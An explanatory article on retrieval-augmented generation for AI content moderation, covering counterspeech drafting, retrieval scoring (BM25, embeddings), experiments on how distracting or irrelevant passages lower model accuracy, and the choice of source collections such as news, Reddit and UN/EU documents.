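# Selecting, ranking and filtering retrieved knowledge for AI-generated moderation

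## What retrieval adds to moderation and where it can fail

Content moderation means deciding what to do about online posts that may break a platform's rules or harm the people they target. Removal is the best-known response, but moderators also restrict accounts, label posts, and sometimes leave a post up and reply to it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. A language model on its own relies on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or outdated, or may not cover the topic. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant text and gives it to the model before the model writes. The collection might hold fact-checks, encyclopedia articles, or a platform's rules and past decisions. Its owner can update it without retraining the model.

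Retrieval can help moderation, but the search can also return text that is irrelevant, false, or written by people who agree with the hateful post.

### Replies, explanations and verdicts

Counterspeech, which many researchers call a counter narrative, is a non-hostile reply that opposes a hateful post. According to the survey *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), the most common definition adds that it draws on credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. Staff at non-governmental organisations (NGOs) write counterspeech, and fact-checkers write a drier version against false claims. Both groups would be users of a drafting system. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini, 2026), 12 NGO operators and 11 fact-checkers revised a model's drafts. *Beyond automation*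 (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, and in most of them people look over the replies before publication.

Explanations matter most for implicit hate, which is hateful meaning conveyed without openly hateful words. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti et al., 2026) gives an Italian example. After a student, Giulia Cecchettin, was killed by her former boyfriend in November 2023, her sister Elena spoke out publicly. Under a headline that proposed Elena as woman of the year, a commenter wrote, without using a slur, that dignity lies in silence and complained that the show must go on. Without outside material, a model explained the comment as a remark about women being exploited to attract audiences. Given the Wikipedia article on the murder, the model identified the intended insult, that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified. Such explanations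 are mainly for moderators, but *Latent Hatred* (2021), a benchmark of implicitly hateful tweets, suggests that a platform could also show users the implied meaning of a post before they publish it.

A verdict is a decision on whether a post breaks a rule. It can come with reasons. For example, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks models for the decision, then for an explanation of two or three sentences and verbatim quotes from the policy. The users are platforms such as Meta, which announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years and keep people in a key role for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites Axios.

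### Writing without sources

Without retrieved knowledge, a language model can make false claims when it replies to hate speech. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2021) reports an example from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, after further training on hateful posts paired with replies. In response to the post "Muslims are invading our country", GPT-2 wrote that there had been 16,938,000 Muslims in the UK in 2016, mentioned a 2% increase outside London, and concluded that this "doesn't seem very significant". The official figure was just above 3 million.

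The reply is fluent and polite, and it includes a statistic, as NGO guidelines recommend. But the number is more than five times too high. Nearly 17 million people would be about a quarter of the UK's population. If an operator had skimmed the draft and published it, the error would have given the poster stronger evidence for an "invasion" than the original post contained.

Researchers call this hallucination. A language model produces likely continuations of a text. After the words "there were", a precise-looking number is a likely continuation whether or not it is correct, and the model does not look the figure up. Chung and colleagues add that a model's stored knowledge goes out of date because it stops at the training date, while hate often follows events in the news.

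GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a current model would probably get this particular population right, but the general problem remains. Martone and colleagues describe more recent counterspeech, written by a language model without external knowledge, as generic and often containing made-up information. Generic replies are a less obvious failure, but *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) lists them alongside factual unreliability as the reasons to ground counterspeech in retrieved documents.

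Verdicts also need grounding in a platform's current rules, because rules differ between platforms and change over time. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that a platform can put its policy in the prompt and change it without building a new training set, but that minor changes in the policy's wording can alter decisions about identical content.

### From collection to checked text

Suppose an NGO wants a draft reply to the post that GPT-2 answered so badly. The work starts long before the post arrives, when someone decides which sources to admit to a collection. A program then cuts them into passages, usually of a sentence or a paragraph each. In *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026) built a set of counterspeech dialogues for developing and testing such systems, and admitted fact-checking articles and NGO reports to their collection. For a post about invasion, official population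 figures would also be useful.

When the post comes in, the program forms a query. The simplest query is the post itself. A better one might add words that a good answer would contain but the post lacks, such as "census" or "population".

The retriever then scores every passage in the collection against the query and returns a list of candidates. It has to be fast because a collection can contain millions of passages, so it uses a fairly crude measure of relevance. A slower model, the reranker, reads the post together with each candidate and reorders the list. The k highest-ranked passages, or top-k, go forward. The builder sets k, often between three and ten.

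Ranking always puts some passage first, even when the collection holds nothing useful, so a filter is needed to discard passages that fall below an absolute standard. Crescenzi and colleagues, for instance, drop Wikipedia sentences that are not similar enough to the post. If no passage passes the filter, the system needs a rule for whether to write without evidence or hand the post to a person.

In the generation step, the model receives the post, the remaining passages and its instructions, and writes the reply. The draft is then checked against the passages. If it gives a population of 3 million, a passage should give that number for the same country and year. Chung and colleagues recommend such a check, and want an NGO operator to make the final decision regardless of the result.

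Real systems merge or skip some of these steps. The order still matters when something goes wrong, because a reranker cannot promote a passage that the retriever missed, and the model cannot cite a statistic that isn't in the collection.

### Keyword scoring and embedding similarity

Most retrievers score passages by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by a mixture of the two.

The standard keyword method is BM25. It adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the passage:

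$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\,(1-b+b\,L/\bar{L})}$$

Here N is the number of passages in the collection and n<sub>t</sub> is the number that contain the word t, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction depends on f<sub>t</sub>, the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and on the passage's length L relative to the average length. The builder sets k<sub>1</sub> and b, typically near 1.2 and 0.75. With k<sub>1</sub> at 1.2, a second occurrence of a word in a passage of average length raises that word's contribution by 38% rather than doubling it.

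In an invented collection of 1,000 passages, "country" occurs in 200 passages, "Muslims" in 100 and "invading" in 10, which gives the words weights of 1.61, 2.30 and 4.56. If each matching word occurs once in a passage of average length, the fraction equals 1 and the passage's score is the sum of the matching words' weights. A sentence about the Normans invading the country in 1066 scores 4.56 + 1.61 = 6.17. A sentence stating that the census counted about three million Muslims matches only "Muslims" and scores 2.30.

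Embedding similarity avoids this dependence on exact words. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the lists: multiply them position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists,

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

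where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. A result of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 that they have nothing in common. Real embeddings are long (Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, use lists of 768 numbers) and the positions have no readable labels. For a toy version, let three numbers measure how far a text concerns Muslims, people entering a country, and medieval war. The post might be (4, 3, 0) and the census sentence (5, 0, 0). Both have length 5, so the cosine is (4 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.80. The Norman sentence, at (0, 3, 4), gets 9 / 25 = 0.36.

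The table adds a third invented passage, a hostile one, with the embedding (3, 4, 0).

| Passage | BM25 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The Normans were invading the country in 1066 | 6.17 | 0.36 |
| The census counted about three million Muslims | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Muslims are invading Europe and nobody stops them | 6.86 | 0.96 |

BM25 and embeddings both ranked the hostile passage first, but only embeddings ranked the census passage above the one about the Normans. BM25 has its own strengths, such as matching names and slang that an embedding model may handle poorly.

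### Irrelevant, distracting and misleading passages

The Norman sentence is irrelevant to the post. Real systems produce equally odd matches. In an example from Brook and Markov, a post reported that Trump had sought visas for foreign workers, and a tool that links names to Wikipedia returned a description of trump cards. A human reader spots such an irrelevant passage at once.

A distracting passage is on the right topic but lacks the information needed and draws the model towards a wrong answer. If the reply to the "invasion" post needs the UK's Muslim population, a sentence giving Europe's Muslim population would be distracting. It may be true, and it would score well on both measures above, but the model could present the European figure as the UK's.

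A misleading passage is false or supports a wrong conclusion. If someone had published GPT-2's reply on a website included in the NGO's collection, the sentence about 16,938,000 Muslims would have been a misleading passage. It is on topic and gives exactly the figure required. Checking the draft against its sources would miss the error, because the draft would match the source. Catching it would require judging the source itself or finding a second source that disagrees.

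These labels describe a passage in relation to a particular post. The census sentence is useful against a claim of invasion but nearly useless against "Islam is a disease". Some posts need no outside passage. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) warns that forced retrieval can add noise that masks a post's sarcasm, even though a model without outside knowledge hallucinates facts when it judges other implicitly hateful posts.

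### Stance

In ordinary question answering, text that resembles the question often contains the answer. A hateful post is usually an assertion, and the text that most resembles an assertion is another statement of it. This is why the hostile passage is at the top of both columns in the table. Moderation therefore has to consider stance, meaning whether a passage supports or opposes the claim in the post. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, the query "islam, disease", taken from the post "Islam is a disease", returned a question about whether Muslims want to heal from the disease.

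Neither BM25 nor embedding similarity is built to detect stance. BM25 scores "Muslims are not invading our country" almost the same as its opposite. Embeddings may reflect the "not", but the shared topic can easily outweigh it.

Hate speech and the replies to it share much of their wording, so deleting every passage that sounds hateful would not solve the problem. Fact-checks usually begin by repeating the false claim. If a program splits the article between the claim and the word "False", the collection will contain a passage that closely matches hateful posts but includes no correction.

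Whether to retrieve an opposing passage depends on what the system is generating. A reply needs evidence against the claim. An explanation may need text from the poster's own side, such as a definition of slang used in a misogynist forum, because the aim is to work out what the poster meant. A verdict needs the relevant rule or past case, whether or not it favours removal.

### What an error costs

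A bad reply appears in public under the name of whoever posted it. Cosola and colleagues note that factual errors can undermine the authority of the source and make counterspeech less persuasive. The reply may also repeat the claim it was meant to oppose if the retrieved passage shared the post's stance. Expert review prevents many of these problems but takes time, and the system saves little of that time if the expert has to look up every figure again.

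A bad explanation does harm by influencing the moderator's judgement. A vague one may do little harm, since *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that moderators often ignore generic explanations. A specific but wrong one is probably worse. It can attach a hateful meaning to an innocent remark, which amounts to a false accusation if shown to the person who wrote it, or it can explain away a real insult. Citing a real source makes either mistake look researched.

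A wrong verdict directly removes speech that the rules allow or leaves up a post that attacks someone. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, lists bias, hallucination and trouble with sarcasm and coded language among the known risks. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems often take down posts they should not, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta rejected the criticism, said that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, and pointed to its appeals process. That dispute concerns AI enforcement in general, but retrieval adds another way for errors to spread. When a system decides new posts by looking up precedents, one wrongly labelled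 case can sway the decision on every similar post until somebody corrects the label.

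## How much harm irrelevant and distracting passages do

If a reply needs the UK's Muslim population, a sentence about the Norman conquest and a sentence giving Europe's Muslim population are both useless, but they are unlikely to do equal harm. Researchers have measured this harm mostly in question answering, where each question has a known answer, so they can add a useless passage to the model's input and count how many answers go wrong.

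### Early experiments

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school maths problems that models of the time could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. In the added sentence, Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model then treated Maria as buying soap every ten months and answered $960.

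OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Each problem had many such versions, and the model solved all of them for only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later built a more tightly controlled test of this kind and found that training on strong distractors made models more robust.

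In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with retrieved passages. They gave models 10,000 real Google queries, each with the Wikipedia passage containing the answer and a varying number of useless passages. Their distracting passages were the retriever's highest-scoring results that lacked the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, one might be about the colour of his first wife's horse. When the right passage was next to the question, Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, answered 56% of the questions correctly with no distracting passages, 43% with one and 38% with 18. When the right passage was in the middle of the 18 distracting passages, accuracy fell to 18%.

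Adding one random Wikipedia passage to the right passage lowered Llama2's accuracy to 49%, but adding 14 raised it to 59%, slightly above its score with the right passage alone. Adding random passages to ordinary search results also raised accuracy, by up to 35% in relative terms, or about 7 points on a base of 19%. Strings of random words improved accuracy too.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced this result and traced most of it to the prompt. The original instructions asked for an answer of at most five tokens (words or parts of words), let the model reply "NO-RES" instead of answering, and cut the output off after 15 tokens. Models often refused or hit the limit, especially when the input was short. Llama3, a newer model, scored 14.6% with the right passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With the right passage alone, most of its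 outputs contained placeholder text copied from the instructions. With a clearer prompt and a 100-token limit, it scored 87.0% with the right passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random ones added.

Across five models, adding the 14 random passages now lowers scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a second wording of the prompt, one model gained about 2 points, so the benefit has not vanished entirely, but it is too weak to justify padding prompts with random text. The replication also casts some doubt on the size of the losses from distracting passages, because Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced those losses only under the old settings, where even a single random passage had lowered Llama2's score by 8 points.

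### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Some of the same researchers went on to treat distraction as a matter of degree. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question q and one passage p that does not contain the answer. They instruct it to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. A perfect reader would always abstain. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not:

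$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.03, the passage scores 0.97. The measure takes little compute because a program can read the probability without generating any text. But a model may be able to answer without the passage and do so despite the instruction, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the score to rank passages for the same question.

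To find hard distractors, they first needed to be sure that a passage really lacked the answer. They threw out any passage that contained the reference answer, or that implied it according to a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They then gathered candidates in several ways. One was an ordinary embedding search of Wikipedia, with and without a reranker. Another was a skewed search, which subtracts the embedding of the answer from the embedding of the question,

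$$E_{\text{skewed}} = E(q) - \lambda\,E(a)$$

and so looks for text close to the question but far from its answer. The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer, and a value of 1 worked best.

They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four kinds. Some covered a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question asked for Lincoln's. Others described a hypothetical setting in which the answer would be different. The last two kinds mentioned a wrong answer and either denied it ("It is a common misconception that...") or hedged it ("The Pyramids may have been built...").

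Ordinary search followed by reranking produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, though another method beat it for about 48% of questions. Among the written passages, the hedged wrong answers were the most distracting on average and the related-topic passages the least. Offering something the model could mistake for the answer therefore seems to make a passage more distracting than merely sharing the question's topic. Seven models largely agreed on which passages were distracting, which suggests that a builder could screen passages with a small model and get roughly the same results as with a larger one.

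Amiraz and colleagues next tested models with a distractor beside the passage containing the right answer. They called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the right passage alone, then the percentage points lost when a distractor was added. Models are listed from smallest to largest, and the number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

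| Model | Right passage only (%) | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points, even for the 70-billion-parameter model, although the prompt also contained the right answer. Amiraz and colleagues expect errors to be much more common when retrieval fails and the prompt holds only distractors, and their training experiment fits that. On test questions without a relevant passage, Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.8% correctly. Training on ordinary search results raised this to 21.0%, and training on hard distractors raised it to 32.0%. When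 the right passage was present, training on hard distractors gave slightly lower accuracy than training on ordinary search results (59.8% against 62.4%).

### Why a better retriever can return worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking distract more than those further down. Adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five.

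This happens because a better search removes irrelevant passages that the model could easily ignore, such as the Norman sentence a crude search returns, and leaves the ones that look most like an answer. Passages that were wrongly ranked as relevant are likely to mislead the model too, and a filter that relies on the same relevance score will tend to let them through. Cuconasu and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they switched to a retriever trained specifically to reject near-misses. Llama2 scored 41% with one of that retriever's distractors in the prompt, compared with 43% for the standard retriever.

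These results don't justify using a worse retriever, because the averages cover only the irrelevant passages, and a better retriever also finds the right passage more often. In a more realistic test by Cuconasu and colleagues, BM25 ranked a passage containing the answer first for 30% of questions, compared with 25% for the embedding retriever. Final accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher with BM25.

The number of passages matters too, and the first distractor may do a large share of the harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of the total loss that comes from the first 10% of hard distractors. By a similar calculation from Cuconasu and colleagues' figures for Llama2, the first of 18 distractors accounts for 73% of the loss when the right passage is next to the question, and 32% when it is furthest away. Cutting k from ten to five may therefore help less than expected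 if the five still include a distractor.

### How far newer models still suffer

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that reason at length before answering. On one set of questions that require several documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% without added text, 81% with a random document and 33% with a distractor. On another set, the distractor lowered its score by less than 2 points. Because a language model wrote these distractors to fit each question, they are probably harsher than what a search would return.

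Distractors sometimes hurt a stronger model more than a weaker one. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 38% and the weaker gpt-oss-120b's by 30%. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved their results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues think the models relied on whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps.

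*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) instead used real documents, with 270 questions about long PDFs such as research papers, manuals and financial reports. Each question came with its source document, either alone or with two or four extra documents, which were either on the same topic or random. The random documents were the same-topic extras from other questions, which kept the two groups similar in length. The figures are the percentages of answers that an LLM judge marked correct.

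| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| 2 on the topic | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 on the topic | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Topical documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, a statistically significant difference when the two sizes are pooled (p = 0.016). Gemini's score barely changed. Luo and colleagues call the result directional because one point is fewer than three questions and they ran each condition only once. Lengths were also imperfectly matched.

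These models lost at most about 6 points when given documents that a search might really return, but they could lose ten times as much when given distractors written for the question. A builder should expect losses near the low end in normal use, but should not rely on that if people can write text for the system to find. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better, but Lee and colleagues' results are a reason to test that rather than assume it.

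### What happens inside the model

An irrelevant sentence can lower a model's score for the correct answer even when it contains no plausible wrong answer. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, and these scores determine the probabilities. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied small open models using prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" before that prompt lowered the score of "Berlin" by 2.3. If the other scores stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" would fall to about a tenth of what they were.

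The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score of "Berlin" by 1.8. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports a similar case, where a sentence about the language of Russia helped a model complete a sentence about the language of Argentina. Without the sentence about Russia, the model's top continuations included "love" and "football". A related sentence can evidently help by showing what kind of answer fits, as long as the model does not copy the answer from it.

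Irrelevant text does part of its damage through a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. Kukreja and colleagues call these few "intrusion heads". In a clean prompt, they use the question to add support for "Berlin". When an irrelevant sentence comes first, some of their attention shifts to it. They start promoting words such as "computers", and they add less support for "Berlin", mainly because they take less information from the question. The model's stored information about Germany seems to remain intact.

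Kukreja and colleagues then blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the supplied context. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over two maths tasks and two question-answering tasks. Blocking 20 heads recovered only about 30%, probably because some of the extra heads also attend to useful evidence. In another experiment, they replaced the model's internal state at the final position with the state from a run without distractors, which recovered 97.6%. This is useful only as a diagnosis, because the second run requires already knowing which text to leave out.

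The blocking method is closer to practical use, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. The evidence comes from four models with about 7 billion parameters and no chat training. It is unknown whether the same heads explain errors in much larger models.

### The cost of a longer input

Extra passages also make the input longer, and length alone can do harm. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this by putting filler between the evidence and the question. They used essays, then blank space, and finally masked tokens, which the model could not attend to. With masking, only the distance between evidence and question changed, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test still fell from 62.8% to 51.5% with 3,750 masked tokens and to 41.7% with 30,000.

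Larger commercial models mostly lost fewer points. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the same test and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, but a Claude model lost 67.6, far more than it lost on any other task. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, adding four random documents roughly tripled the input and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.5 points, while adding four topical documents lowered it by 5.6.

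For most moderation systems, length is probably the smaller problem. Ten passages of 100 words come to about 1,300 tokens, well below the shortest filler that Du and colleagues masked. Length matters more if the prompt holds a full policy manual and dozens of precedents. Du and colleagues suggest having the model first copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy alone. This raised a small Mistral model's score from 35.5% to 66.7% on maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler. The method works only if the model picks the right evidence, which distracting passages make difficult.

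### From question answering to moderation

Near-misses probably do more harm than unrelated text in moderation, as they did in maths problems, Wikipedia questions and, for at least one current model, long documents. They are also common in moderation. For example, the text retrieved for a verdict on an attack against a religious group may include the rule on harassing individuals. The selection effect in ranking probably applies to moderation too, since it depends on how search works and very little on what the model does afterwards.

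The sizes of the losses transfer much less well to moderation. Unlike a factual question, a hateful post has many acceptable replies, and a model writing counterspeech can leave out a poor passage. But because there is no single correct reply to check against, a wrong figure copied from a passage is harder to notice. For verdicts, the post itself often contains enough to decide the case, and a bad passage can then lead the model to get wrong a decision it would have got right unaided.

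One of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks, BBQ, is closer to moderation because it tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. The paper's text attributes these drops to random distractors, but its results table lists both lower scores under distractors written for each question. Random documents lowered the scores by 4 and 6 points. Even so, text with no hostile purpose can apparently make a model's judgements about social groups much worse, and moderation systems routinely make such judgements.

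Fact-checks need particular care because they constantly describe false beliefs in order to correct them, and a model can mistake the false belief for the answer. Amiraz and colleagues asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage said that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer. The danger may be mostly to small models, because the same passage had a distracting effect of only 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) also found that accuracy was often higher with negated passages than with other distractors, such as passages that contradict the right answer.

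The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments tested a passage that argues for the post's own side. They only distinguished passages that contain the answer from passages that don't. Direct tests on moderation are rare, although at least one study of hate explanations tested random knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues' measure, the distracting effect, could be adapted to moderation. The model would be told to reply using only the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage contains no evidence against the post's claim. A hostile passage that still drew a reply would score high. Amiraz and colleagues expect their measure to work outside question answering, but they have not tested it there.

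## Choosing the collection to search

A search can return only what is in its collection, so choosing the sources is the first chance to keep out hostile or useless passages. Researchers who build counterspeech systems have searched news archives, Wikipedia, the live web, Reddit arguments, ready-made replies, and documents from public institutions. These sources differ in authority, tone, the groups they cover, how fast they go out of date, and the errors they tend to contain. Nobody seems to have compared them all while keeping the rest of the system the same, so much of the evidence is indirect.

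### News, Wikipedia and live web search

Chung and colleagues, who built the first complete pipeline of this kind, searched the Newsroom corpus of news articles and the WikiText-103 set of Wikipedia articles. Such archives cover a wide range of topics, and editors have reviewed much of the text. But they contain nothing about the crime or rumour behind this week's hateful posts until someone updates them.

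News articles also repeat hateful claims when reporting on them. *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2024) reproduces a knowledge passage paired with a post that asks for proof of the Holocaust. The passage, which seems to come from a news story about search results, gives the headlines of two articles denying the Holocaust. Only its last sentence answers the post, by saying that close to 100 witnesses testified at the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The model reply consists of only that sentence.

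Live web search solves the problem of outdated collections. *Fact-based Counter Narrative Generation to Combat Hate Speech* (Wilk, Shomee and colleagues, 2025) combined background knowledge from Newsroom and a commercial web search service. The system's replies averaged 0.915 for factuality, compared with 0.69 to 0.741 for three competing systems. Those systems differed in more than their sources, so the result doesn't show how much web search contributed.

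*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) measures how much web search contributes to the factual accuracy of replies. A small language model first sorts each post into one of five types. Misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories trigger a web search, while dehumanising language and plain expressions of disgust do not, because they make no claim that evidence could refute. Switching off the search lowered the factual score from 0.969 to 0.832. The score depends on whether a separate model finds the reply's claims supported by reference evidence, so it would miss an error in that evidence.

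Nath and colleagues also sorted 100 of the search results by type of website. They classed 58 as institutional or academic, 34 as mainstream information sites such as Wikipedia, 6 as social media and 2 as potentially low-quality. With so small a sample, the true share of low-quality results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The type of website is also weak evidence of whether a given sentence was true or opposed the post. People who want to mislead the system can also publish pages for its web search to find.

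### Reddit arguments and ready-made replies

*ReZG*, a system by Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2023), takes its material from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum supplies conversational language and counter-arguments, both of which a reply to a hateful post needs. But its users are anonymous and nobody has to check their facts. The arguments also oppose whatever the original poster believed, so if that person defended immigration, the stored replies may attack it.

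A collection of finished counter narratives avoids much of this uncertainty about stance. A program can match the new post to similar hateful posts and return the replies attached to them, so the resemblance between hateful posts becomes an advantage. But expert-written replies take time to write and contain little evidence. *RAUCG* (2023), an earlier version of *ReZG*, searches outside such datasets partly because they are slow to extend.

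Bayat, Gensale and Cagliero (2026), in *Adversarial Generation of Multi-Turn Debates for Hate Speech Mitigation via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had language models write the collection instead. In each debate, one model defends a hateful position on a topic such as immigration or disability, and another answers it over eight rounds. An LLM judge scores each answer for directness, persuasiveness and use of evidence. Rounds that average at least 6 out of 10 enter the collection. When a new post arrives, the system looks for similar hateful sentences and retrieves the answers linked to them.

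Twelve raters with PhD-level education gave the resulting replies higher scores than replies written without retrieval. For the best of three models, Llama-4-Scout, the average score rose from 6.57 to 7.77 out of 10. Evidence quality improved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points across the models, while effectiveness improved by 1.0 to 1.6. The score for each criterion, such as directness or relevance, is a multiple of one sixth or one seventh, which suggests that it comes from only six or seven ratings. Bayat and colleagues also report better scores than *ReZG*, including 59.6% against 44.5% for evidence quality. But Damo and colleagues could not obtain *ReZG*'s code or data even on request, so the comparison may rely on previously published scores.

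Bayat and colleagues report no check of the debates against outside sources, which is the main weakness. An invented statistic can raise a judge's score for evidence, enter the collection and later be retrieved as knowledge. One of their sample replies refers to research that "has consistently shown" the causes of racial disparities, without naming any. Such a collection can supply arguments and phrasing, but a builder should not treat it as evidence.

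### A collection of UN and EU documents

Damo and colleagues, by contrast, used only institutional documents. They searched the United Nations Digital Library, the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, and the website of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights for English documents from 2000 to 2025. They used GPT-5 to help expand the search terms for people of colour, migrants, Muslims, Jews, women, LGBT+ people and people with disabilities. They collected 32,792 documents, ranging from resolutions and directives to surveys of discrimination. A program divided these into about 3.2 million paragraphs of at most 150 tokens.

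The hateful posts came from Multi-Target CONAN, a dataset of 5,003 posts paired with replies that people and a language model wrote together. For each post, the system retrieved three paragraphs, using the post as the query. Damo and colleagues compared BM25 with two embedding retrievers, Sentence-BERT and the newer BGE-M3. They also compared four small language models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Command-R-7B and Mistral-7B.

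The chosen model summarised each paragraph in two sentences, then wrote a reply of at most two sentences from the three summaries. The summarising prompt did not include the hateful post, so a summary could omit the one figure that a reply needed. The writing prompt required the model to use the summaries, so it could not leave out a useless one.

Twenty-six volunteers compared replies to ten of the posts. They rated factuality from 1 to 3 and said whether each reply was likely to persuade. The table shows their ratings when BGE-M3 was the retriever, along with automatic safety scores (1 is safest) for the full set of posts.

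| Model | Factuality, without → with retrieval | Rated effective (%), without → with | Safety, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.89 → 2.41 | 57 → 73 | 0.993 → 0.982 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.14 → 2.50 | 66 → 76 | 0.987 → 0.972 |
| Command-R-7B | 1.85 → 2.25 | 46 → 66 | 0.988 → 0.974 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.77 → 2.16 | 42 → 60 | 0.992 → 0.979 |

Retrieval improved factuality and effectiveness for all four models. The dataset's own replies did worst, with a factuality score of 1.38 and 18% rated effective, which supports the view that ready-made counter narratives contain few facts. But ten posts are a small sample, and "factuality" here means roughly how many correct new facts a reply contains. The guidelines do not require raters to look up the facts, and the written scales for factuality and cogency appear to be swapped, although the worked examples are correct.

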